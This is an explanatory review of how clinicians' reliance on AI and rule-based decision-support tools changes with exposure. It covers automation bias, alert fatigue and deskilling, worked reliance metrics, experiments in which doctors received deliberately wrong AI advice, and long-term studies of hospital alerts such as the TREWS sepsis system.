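# Learning curves and changing clinician reliance in the evaluation of clinical AI

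## Evaluation stages and the ways clinicians' reliance changes

A decision support tool is software that gives a clinician a warning, finding or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Some tools follow fixed rules, such as alerting a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. Others use machine learning to mark a suspicious area on a mammogram, point out a polyp during a colonoscopy, or warn that a patient may be developing sepsis.

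An AI tool that advises clinicians can help patients only through what clinicians do with it, so its accuracy alone does not show whether it is useful. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the evidence on AI-assisted diagnosis and found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

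How clinicians use a tool also changes with exposure, which is the number of cases, or the length of time, in which they have already used it. They may learn where the tool is weak, stop checking it, or stop reading its warnings. A study of the first fortnight and a study of the second year may therefore measure different effects of the same software. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, a little over half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour.

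### From stored data to routine use

Developers usually begin by counting how often the tool is right on past scans or records for which they already know the answer, ideally from a hospital that supplied none of the training cases. The next stage is silent evaluation, in which the tool runs on current patients while its output stays hidden from the staff who treat them. This can expose problems that tests on stored data miss, such as missing inputs or a different mix of patients. Neither stage can measure reliance, because no clinician has yet seen the tool's advice.

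That happens in an early live evaluation, a small study of a tool's first use by clinicians caring for real patients. Investigators look mainly for safety problems, confusing screens and a poor fit with the working day, and they may change the tool as they go. A definitive trial is a randomised trial large enough to decide whether the tool improves the outcome that matters. If it does, hospitals adopt the tool for routine use and, ideally, keep monitoring it. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, recommends much the same order, with the stages matched to the possible harm. Not every tool passes through every stage, but some, such as AI Consult, a tool for clinicians in Kenya, have gone from a first rollout to a large randomised trial.

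The evaluation stages follow an order similar to the phases of drug testing, but the user's experience matters more for decision support than for drugs. A tablet's effect on the body hardly depends on how often the doctor has prescribed it, whereas decision support is closer to surgery, where the result can depend a great deal on how often the surgeon has performed the operation. Users also have different amounts of experience with the tool at each stage. An early live evaluation may end before they have settled into any habit. A definitive trial lasts longer, and its organisers may set aside an induction period at the start for users to become familiar with the tool, while routine use goes on for years.

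### Four terms for what users do

A researcher can detect automation bias or calibrated reliance in a single session, because both describe how a clinician behaves at one moment. Alert fatigue and deskilling are changes that occur with exposure, so detecting them requires at least two points in time, or two groups with different histories of exposure.

Automation bias means following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated both errors in one sitting. In the study, 120 medical students worked through nine scenarios on a simulated prescribing system, each containing one prescribing error. The students missed the error in 49% of scenarios without decision support and in 8% with correct alerts. When the system failed to flag the real error and raised a false alarm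 about a safe drug, they missed the error in 78% and withheld the safe drug in 64%. They had been told that the alerts were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Only seven of the students had any earlier training in electronic prescribing, so automation bias does not need months to develop.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) uses the term "automation complacency" for poor monitoring of automated systems, and warns that vigilance may fall over time when a tool rarely errs. Wang and Baiocchi call automation bias "developing" when a user becomes more likely to agree with an algorithm, right or wrong, the more they have used it.

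Alert fatigue is a decline in a clinician's response to warnings, including correct ones, after receiving many of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two mechanisms. In cognitive overload, a clinician has too much information at that moment to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones. In desensitisation, a clinician responds less to the same alert as they grow used to it. Reducing uninformative alerts or simplifying the work addresses overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look addresses desensitisation. Only desensitisation is strictly an effect of exposure, but either mechanism could cause a low response rate on a given day.

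Calibrated reliance means following advice more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. In Sánchez's account, a calibrated clinician forms a view before consulting the tool, treats its output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. Calibration is a matter of degree, and a user may have it on the first day or acquire it slowly. Acquiring it is the desired change in reliance.

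Deskilling is a loss of unaided performance caused by earlier use of a tool. AHRQ's example is a radiologist who gradually becomes less proficient at reading scans without the algorithm. To detect deskilling, researchers have to take the tool away and compare the clinician's performance with what it would have been had they never used it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, where a trainee fails to develop an ability because the AI does the work that would have built it, and mis-skilling, where a clinician learns the tool's mistakes. There is little direct evidence of deskilling. Sánchez found one study of clinicians' unaided performance after routine AI use, a before-and-after comparison in colonoscopy.

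### Why reliance needs two rates

The simplest measure of reliance, how often the clinician's final decision matches the AI's advice, is a poor one because it also counts clinicians who would have reached the same answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the user decides first and the AI then disagrees. For a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so the user can switch to correct advice, switch to wrong advice, keep a correct first answer, or keep a wrong one.

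*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns these counts into two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the number of switches to correct advice, divided by all disagreements in which the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of refusals of wrong advice, divided by all disagreements in which the user was right at first.

Suppose a clinician and an AI initially disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them and the clinician in the other 30. A wary new user switches to the AI's answer in 40% of the cases and a habituated user in 90%, both regardless of whether the AI is right. A calibrated user accepts 90% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. The last two rows of the table show the new and habituated users with a worse AI, which is right in only 40 of the disagreements, leaving the unaided clinician right in 60.

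| User | AI right in | Errors corrected | New errors made | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 70 | 28 | 12 | 46 |
| Habituated | 70 | 63 | 27 | 66 |
| Calibrated | 70 | 63 | 6 | 87 |
| New | 40 | 16 | 24 | 52 |
| Habituated | 40 | 36 | 54 | 42 |

With the better AI, final accuracy rises from 46 to 66 as the user becomes habituated, so a trial that reported only final accuracy would show a growing benefit. But the habituated user also makes more than twice as many new errors as the new user, and in each of them the clinician gave up a correct answer about a patient. The calibrated user corrects the same 63 errors as the habituated user but makes only 6 new ones.

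A switching rate alone cannot distinguish these users. The calibrated user switches in 69 of the 100 cases. Someone who switched at random in 69% of cases would correct about 48 errors and introduce about 21 new ones, ending with 58 right answers compared with the calibrated user's 87. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same criticism of agreement and switching rates, each used in 8 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

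With the worse AI, each extra switch lowers accuracy on average. The new user gets 8 fewer cases right than with no AI, and the habituated user gets 18 fewer. In general, suppose a user switches in a share *s* of disagreements, equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, and the AI is right in a share *a* of disagreements. The net gain per 100 disagreements is then 100 × *s* × (2*a* − 1), which is negative when *a* is below one half. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of developing automation bias, too, growing agreement helps only if the algorithm is right more than half the time.

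In the example, the threshold of one half applies only to cases where the clinician and the AI disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the AI can be right in most disagreements only if it is more accurate overall than the unaided clinician. An AI that is right in 85% of all cases is wrong in most of its disagreements with a clinician who is right in 90%. The same tendency to defer to the AI may therefore help a junior doctor's patients but harm a specialist's.

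In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject AI advice on 21 written cases each, and made the advice wrong in 11. Participants accepted 568 of 680 correct recommendations (84%) and 374 of 748 wrong ones (50%). A pooled acceptance rate of 66% would have hidden both this gap and how often participants accepted wrong advice. These figures only approximate the two rates defined above, because participants recorded no answer of their own before seeing the AI's, and some acceptances must simply be agreement. The researchers also counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

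### Why an effect changes between stages

If an early live evaluation finds a large benefit and the definitive trial a small one, it is tempting to conclude that users grew careless or tired of the tool. Perhaps they did, but several other things may have changed as well:

- Users' experience with the tool. The same people may follow its advice more, less or more selectively after long use.
- Which users take part. An early study may draw on volunteers, a later one on whole departments. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than less experienced ones, though the studies did not all agree.
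- The tool. Developers may have released a new version, moved the threshold for an alert or redesigned the screen.
- Training and support. In a small study, someone from the project may be on hand to answer questions.
- The patients. Disease may be rarer or harder to spot in the later study, or the tool may perform worse on a new population.
- The outcome measured. Agreement with an expert panel is easier to shift than deaths.
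- Selection of good results. Small studies give noisy estimates, and the tools that go forward tend to be those with flattering ones.

Only the first is a learning effect. Even there, evaluators have to separate experience with the tool from general experience, since a junior doctor improves over a year with or without software. Wang and Baiocchi make this distinction, noting that general experience, drift in the patient population and resource shortages can all change a tool's effect over time even if clinicians don't become habituated to it.

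Selection can make the measured benefit fall steeply even if nobody's behaviour changes. For example, many tools might each truly raise accuracy by 2 percentage points, while estimates from small studies scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 4 points. If only tools with an estimate above 6 points go on to a large trial, their early estimates will average about 8 points. Their estimates in the large trials will average about 2, which is three quarters lower.

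The best measurements of the other items come from outside AI. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, matched 39 pilot studies of behavioural programmes on childhood obesity with the larger trials that followed. They compared pairs in which the pilot had some feature that the larger trial dropped with pairs that never had it. Effects shrank by an additional 0.33 standard deviations where experts had delivered the pilot, 0.35 where staff had received extra support, 0.34 where the pilot had been shorter and 0.36 where it had used weaker measures. Differences in who received the programme had no clear influence. Clinicians who use a decision support tool are more like the people who delivered these programmes than the children who received them, which is a reason to examine carefully who the early users are. The sizes of these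 differences may not apply to software. Study length is also ambiguous, because users get more exposure in a longer trial and may learn during it.

### From scepticism to over-reliance, perhaps

One plausible pattern is that new users start out doubtful, checking each recommendation against their own judgement and rejecting a good deal of correct advice. As the tool repeatedly proves right, checking comes to seem a waste of time, and they begin to accept wrong advice. If this happens, a short early study with a good tool will understate both its benefit and its harm. For example, the new user has 28 corrections and 12 errors, while the habituated user has 63 and 27.

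*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, however, reports that in a pill-recognition experiment, pharmacists' trust rose by an average of 3 points after a correct AI prediction and fell by 16 after a wrong one. If those averages held throughout, trust would rise overall only if the AI was right more than about 84% of the time. But both changes shrank with repetition, so early mistakes may reduce trust more than late ones. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, the AI was wrong in just over half the cases. Trust fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the 21 cases, and did so in only one of the two case series. Trust is also an uncertain guide to behaviour, since their participants trusted the wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

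The clinical studies also disagree on the direction in which reliance changes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, found over-reliance and related biases in ten, while other studies reported low trust, dismissed alerts, or a collapse of trust once users had seen the AI fail. That clinicians move from scepticism to over-reliance is therefore a hypothesis to test against cases in which researchers followed users for long enough. If it is correct, clinicians will accept both right and wrong advice more often over time. With alert fatigue, they would accept both less often. If they were becoming better at judging when to trust the AI, the gap between how often they accept right and wrong advice would widen.

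## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice are the most direct evidence on automation bias in medicine. Unlike anyone in routine care, the researchers know at the time which of the tool's suggestions are wrong, so they can count how often doctors follow them. Most of these experiments take place in one sitting, so they cannot show whether users later drift from scepticism to over-reliance.

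### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones among forty

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. For each mammogram, the radiologist chose a BI-RADS category, part of a standard system for describing breast findings in which a higher category generally means a stronger suspicion of cancer. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers controlled its suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

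| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well. On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers got between two and three right on average, and very experienced readers got between five and six. There were only five very experienced readers, and they averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

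Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Their average bias score in those cases was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a screening programme, such errors would tend to lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

### What the opening run does to trust

The first ten suggestions, all correct, served to make the system credible, as Sánchez explains. Suppose a reader initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* suggestions, all of them right, the probability that the next one is right is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With *n* = 10, that is 11/12, or about 92%. In the 40 mammograms that followed, the tool was right 70% of the time. A reader who trusted it after the first ten was drawing a reasonable conclusion from an unrepresentative sample.

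A reader has to notice the errors to correct that conclusion. Inexperienced readers agreed with about 80% of the right suggestions. They gave a wrong category in about 80% of the cases with wrong suggestions, and if most of those answers copied the suggestion, they agreed with the tool almost as often when it was wrong. The tool may therefore have seemed about as good after the first ten mammograms as during them, judged by these readers' own ratings. Very experienced readers agreed with at most 55% of the wrong suggestions, so they had more chance to notice that something had changed.

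Every reader had the same opening run, so the experiment can't show how much of the later deference it caused without a second group who saw errors early. Medical experiments that vary when errors appear seem to be rare. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, describes one in which researchers varied the order of correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions, not necessarily from an AI. The order did not affect whether physicians accepted later suggestions, which counts against a strong effect of early correct advice. In the pill-recognition experiment, early errors may have lowered pharmacists' trust more than late ones did, but the two results are compatible if early errors lower trust without much changing what people do.

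Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view of a case. Dratsch's readers chose their category with the suggestion already available, so they may have deferred more than readers who commit to an answer first.

In the mammogram experiment, the average time spent on each mammogram did fall over the session, among both inexperienced and experienced readers. They may have been getting used to the screen or checking less, and reading time alone does not show which.

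### Wrong advice compared with no advice

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is the difference between readings with right advice and readings with wrong advice, since all 50 mammograms came with a suggestion. It therefore doesn't measure the harm done by wrong advice alone. Part of the gap may be the help that readers got from right suggestions, and part may come from differences in difficulty between the mammograms.

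An experiment that included an unaided reading shows how large those parts can be. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities from an invented AI that was right about 18 of them and wrong about 3.

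Accuracy fell from 41% to 25% on the three photographs with wrong advice and rose from 67% to 83% on the other 18. If the researchers had run only the second round, they would have found a gap of 58 points between right and wrong advice, about as large as the gap among Dratsch's inexperienced readers. But 26 of those points existed before anyone saw advice, because the three photographs were harder. Right advice added 16 points to the gap, and wrong advice added the other 16.

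Comparing the unaided round with the second round also gives the two reliance rates. On photographs where the AI's advice was wrong, participants had been right on their own 322 times and kept the right answer 148 times, a relative self-reliance of 46%. On photographs where the advice was right, they had been wrong on their own 1,530 times and switched to the right answer 784 times, a relative AI reliance of 51%. When the AI contradicted them, participants therefore gave up right answers at about the same rate as they corrected wrong ones. The AI reliance rate is the less certain of the two, because the published counts imply an accuracy of 78% with right advice, while the paper reports 83% elsewhere. Some answers would also have changed on a second look without any AI.

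Participants were poorly calibrated but still improved overall, from 64% to 75%, because the AI was right about six photographs out of seven.

The Swedish results also complicate the idea that experience protects against wrong advice. On the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work, and from 35% to 17% among medical students. The experienced doctors ended higher mainly because they had started higher. They were somewhat less likely to abandon a right answer, but they had more right answers to begin with. Three photographs are a small sample, but very experienced radiologists may also have done better than their juniors with wrong suggestions partly because they read mammograms better unaided.

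Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, used errors made by a real model. Their participants were 259 US clinicians who treat patients in hospital. Each worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients, and decided whether to treat for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, clinicians were randomly assigned either to see all of the model's predictions or to use selective prediction, in which the tool withholds predictions likely to do harm and shows a message deferring to the clinician.

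For the conditions that the model mostly got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone, 50% with its predictions, and 55% when the tool withheld its predictions. Withholding predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to the level seen without AI, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken a missing prediction as a hint that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the diagnoses the tool did mention.

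An AI tool can also mislead image readers by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Where the AI had missed a cancer, median sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader caught, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, readers also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This suggests that they overlooked some of the cancers, rather than seeing them and deferring to the AI's opinion. Warning readers to question the AI's findings might not help much in these cases, because the AI had not reported the cancer.

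### Doctors with training in AI

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong AI advice affects doctors trained to use AI. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

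Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

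These averages cover all six cases, but the AI advice contained errors in only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger still among physicians who read the flawed advice. As in the mammogram experiment, though, the comparison is with good advice, so part of the difference may be help that the group given flawed advice didn't get.

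The trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, shows that wrong AI advice could still mislead these physicians after 20 hours of instruction. The course may still have helped, because untrained physicians might have been misled more, but the trial included none for comparison. The course also did not give the physicians long experience with a particular tool, so they could know that language models make mistakes without having learned where this one tends to make them.

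### New and previous users of decision support

Jabbour and colleagues addressed experience more directly by asking participants, at the end of their survey, whether they had ever used a decision support tool in their practice. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among the 181 who had not and by 9 among the 78 who had. When the tool withheld its predictions, the share of needed treatments that clinicians failed to give rose by 13 points among new users and by 2 among previous users. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that previous users may better understand the tools' weaknesses.

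The gap between 12 and 9 percentage points is weak evidence for that. With wrong predictions, both groups were right 52% of the time. The new users' accuracy fell further only because they had done slightly better alone, at 64% compared with 61%. Only 84 new users and 41 previous users saw the wrong predictions, and the 95% confidence interval for the previous users' 52% is 32% to 72%. The researchers presented the comparison as exploratory and did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

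The question about previous use was also broad, covering any decision support tool, and 27 of the 78 said they used one only rarely. The tool in the experiment was new to both groups.

Even a large, precise difference between the groups would not show that anyone had changed. Previous users were more likely to be older, male, and physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Wrong predictions lowered physicians' performance by 10 points and the other clinicians' by 18, so profession could account for some of the gap. People who choose to use decision support may also differ in temperament from those who don't.

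Suppose a sceptical clinician loses 6 points when given wrong advice and a deferential one loses 14, and that neither changes with experience. If 62.5% of previous users are sceptics, their average loss is 0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 14 = 9 points. If 25% of new users are sceptics, their average loss is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 14 = 12 points. These match the observed figures, even though nobody has learned anything. Use could even have made the previous users worse, if they lost only 6 points when they started.

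To detect change in individual clinicians, researchers have to test them repeatedly on cases of similar difficulty, ideally alongside similar clinicians who don't use the tool. Comparing Dratsch's three groups doesn't show this kind of change, because the groups differed in their years of radiology and not in their experience with the system.

### Sixty patients with the outcome in view

Seeing the results of following bad advice may be enough to make doctors stop relying on it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) describe two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors, that provided this feedback. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug of unproven effectiveness. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision,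 the doctor immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

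| | Drug works equally for all | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, so six or seven fewer patients recovered. In the second, doctors gave a useless drug to most of the "high sensitivity" patients and thought it worked for both types. In the first experiment only, the researchers also asked doctors about their general attitude to AI and how reliable they thought this AI was. Neither predicted how they prescribed.

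The doctors' own prescribing helps explain why they didn't learn from the evidence that the AI was wrong. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because more of them received the drug. Anyone who compared total recoveries would think the AI had been right. Comparing only the treated patients would have revealed the mistake, since 70% of them recovered in both groups. In the second experiment, doctors left only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated on average, so they had little chance to see that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

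More exposure would not necessarily help under these conditions, because a doctor who keeps following the label will keep seeing recoveries that appear to support it. A hospital could face the same problem with a tool that predicts who will benefit from a treatment, if staff then treat mainly the patients it selects.

On a more charitable reading, which Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, it was sensible for the doctors to defer to the classification at first, because they knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the classification was faulty. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have good reason not to. This explains the prescribing better than it explains the final ratings, which came after 60 outcomes. But the researchers averaged the prescribing decisions over the whole session, which could hide any fall in the doctors' reliance on the labels.

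### From one session to months of use

Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy in several countries, in tasks as different as reading images and choosing treatments. It also misled specialists and doctors with training in AI. The use of fictitious tools can't fully explain this effect, because the model in the respiratory failure study made its own mistakes. The effect also isn't limited to AI advice, since Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy similarly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

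The size of the effect in practice is much less certain. Advice was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, 3 of 21 eardrums and 3 of 6 written cases in the trial of trained physicians. Sánchez notes that the rate in the mammogram experiment was far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Fewer errors mean less total harm if users respond to each one in the same way. In the eardrum experiment, correct advice added 16 points and wrong advice subtracted 16, so if *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, the average gain is 16 × (1 − 2*w*). That is about 11 points at the experiment's error rate, 6 points if 30% of the advice is wrong, and 14 points if 5% is.

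But users may respond differently when errors are rare. Someone who sees an error in every third case has many chances to become wary, while someone who sees one in every hundred may have stopped checking for errors by then. That person may be more likely to follow the wrong advice than the participants in these experiments were. The formula can't account for this because it treats the harm from each error as fixed.

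No patient was at risk in any of these studies. Doctors might check more carefully when they are responsible for a real person, or less carefully when they are tired and the waiting room is full. In clinical work, a second reader, further tests or a patient's failure to improve can also expose an error, so a mistake that counts as final on a survey form might be corrected within an hour in a hospital.

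The largest limitation of these experiments is that they are short. Dratsch and colleagues feared that radiologists who had come to trust an AI might "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them", Health Imaging reported. Their own experiment used 50 mammograms and was too short to test this.

Differences in feedback also make it harder to extrapolate to clinical practice. The doctors in Vinas's experiment learned the outcome within seconds, whereas a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result and may never hear about a cancer that both they and the AI missed. Radiologists could therefore use the tool on thousands of cases over several months and still learn little about when it is wrong.

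## Response to hospital alerts over months of use

Alerts are the easiest kind of decision support to study over months because the electronic health record logs each alert and the clinician's response. Most of the long-term evidence concerns alerts that follow fixed rules, but it is still useful for evaluating AI because a clinician who dismisses a warning may not know or care how the software produced it.

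### A slow decline over 36 weeks

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. The physicians had been randomly assigned to receive alerts about patients who might qualify for a clinical trial. They responded to about 50% of alerts at first and to 35% in week 36, according to *Study*, a Health Data Management news report on the research. The response rate fell by an estimated 2.7% every two weeks.

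The 2.7% decline is relative. Eighteen declines of 2.7% reduce a rate of 50% to 0.50 × 0.973¹⁸, or about 31%, while eighteen declines of 2.7 percentage points would reduce it almost to zero. The observed rate ended a little above 31% because the decline levelled off. Ancker and colleagues, whose study of alerts appeared five years later, cite the decline as weekly, but a weekly decline of 2.7% would have left a response rate of about 19%.

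Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%. If the response and referral rates are both shares of all alerts, physicians referred a patient in about two-thirds of their responses at the start and about a quarter at the end. Indifference doesn't easily explain this drop, since these physicians were still responding. They may have already referred most of the suitable patients, or learned that many flagged patients did not qualify.

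Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports 907 alerts, about five per physician, or one every seven weeks. That seems too few to cause fatigue, although these physicians presumably received many other kinds of alerts as well. The analysis also measured the trend over calendar time, so the decline could reflect anything that changed during those 36 weeks, including fading interest in the trial. Random assignment can't help identify the cause, because physicians who received no alerts had no responses to compare.

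### Overload on the day or growing indifference

If overload causes alert fatigue, clinicians' response to alerts should recover when the load falls. If desensitisation causes it, their response should keep declining over time, even when the load stays the same. An early study could therefore detect overload within days if its users received as many alerts as they would in routine care, but it would have to run for months to detect desensitisation.

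Ancker and colleagues tested both accounts using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. The clearest results concern reminders, because acceptance of drug warnings had little room to fall.

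| Difference between clinicians | Relative difference in reminder acceptance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more patient visits a year | +1% | 0% to +2% |
| One more reminder per visit | −30% | −40% to −18% |
| 5 percentage points more repeated reminders | −10% | −14% to −5% |
| One more coexisting illness per patient, on average | −51% | −77% to +3% |

The number of reminders per visit predicted acceptance, as did the share of reminders that repeated one the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Patients' other illnesses seemed to have a similar association with acceptance, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. Workload, measured by visits or patients per year, did not predict acceptance.

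Extra reminders may lower the acceptance rate more because visit time is limited than because clinicians grow weary of them. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician has time to act on a fixed number per visit, going from 3.2 to 4.2 reminders would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, which is within the confidence interval for the observed 30% drop. The clinician would be providing as much recommended care as before, despite the lower acceptance rate.

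Clinicians may also override repeated reminders because they have already made a decision. When they had overridden the first reminder about a patient, they overrode 88% of the later ones that year, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. Some of those overrides were probably mistakes, but others would be correct responses to a question the clinician had already answered.

Time since introduction did not consistently predict acceptance. Ancker's team could follow only six new reminders for long enough, using monthly acceptance rates from 46 clinicians. Acceptance of one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, peaked early and then dropped. The researchers thought this was because more patients late in the season were reporting that they had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the remaining three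 showed no clear pattern.

This is evidence against rapid desensitisation to a new reminder, but it comes from only six reminders. Each clinician was also receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year already, so they may have lost interest in reminders generally before the new ones arrived. Both this result and Embi and Leonard's could be right, since Embi and Leonard's alert was for research recruitment and physicians could ignore it without withholding recommended care.

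In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, 20 doctors in Australia, interviewed between August 2024 and March 2025, described both mechanisms. They recalled reading alerts at first and later clicking through them automatically, and they also spoke of overload. Memory is a poor measure of how quickly their behavior changed.

### The TREWS sepsis warnings

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning to warn that a patient may have sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed the system's use at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that licensed the technology.

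TREWS showed each alert as an icon in the clinician's patient list and did not interrupt other work. A clinician who clicked on the icon could see the reasons for the alert and the state of the patient's treatment, and then record whether they thought the patient had sepsis. Responding was optional. A nurse could also look at the alert first and pass it on.

The system flagged 31,591 patient encounters, or 6.7% of those it screened. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the flagged encounters, and for 73% within three hours. In earlier studies of decision support, clinicians typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 TREWS users, reports that at least one of the hospitals had previously used a rule-based sepsis alert that appeared as a pop-up. Some clinicians may have welcomed the new system partly because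 it was quieter than the old one.

Clinicians often responded to an alert without deferring to it. They confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the encounters they evaluated. Among patients whom the researchers later classified as having sepsis, clinicians had confirmed 71% of the alerts, and the published counts imply that they confirmed about 25% of the alerts for other patients. This large gap in confirmation rates between correct and false alerts suggests that clinicians' reliance was fairly well calibrated. But the researchers' definition of sepsis drew partly on orders showing that a clinician suspected infection. A clinician who believed an alert and ordered tests or treatment could therefore make the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case, which would exaggerate the gap.

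After statistical adjustment, clinicians with recent experience of TREWS were 22% more likely than others to evaluate a new alert on a sepsis patient within three hours (95% confidence interval 19% to 26%). They were also less likely to dismiss an alert on a patient with sepsis. But clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours.

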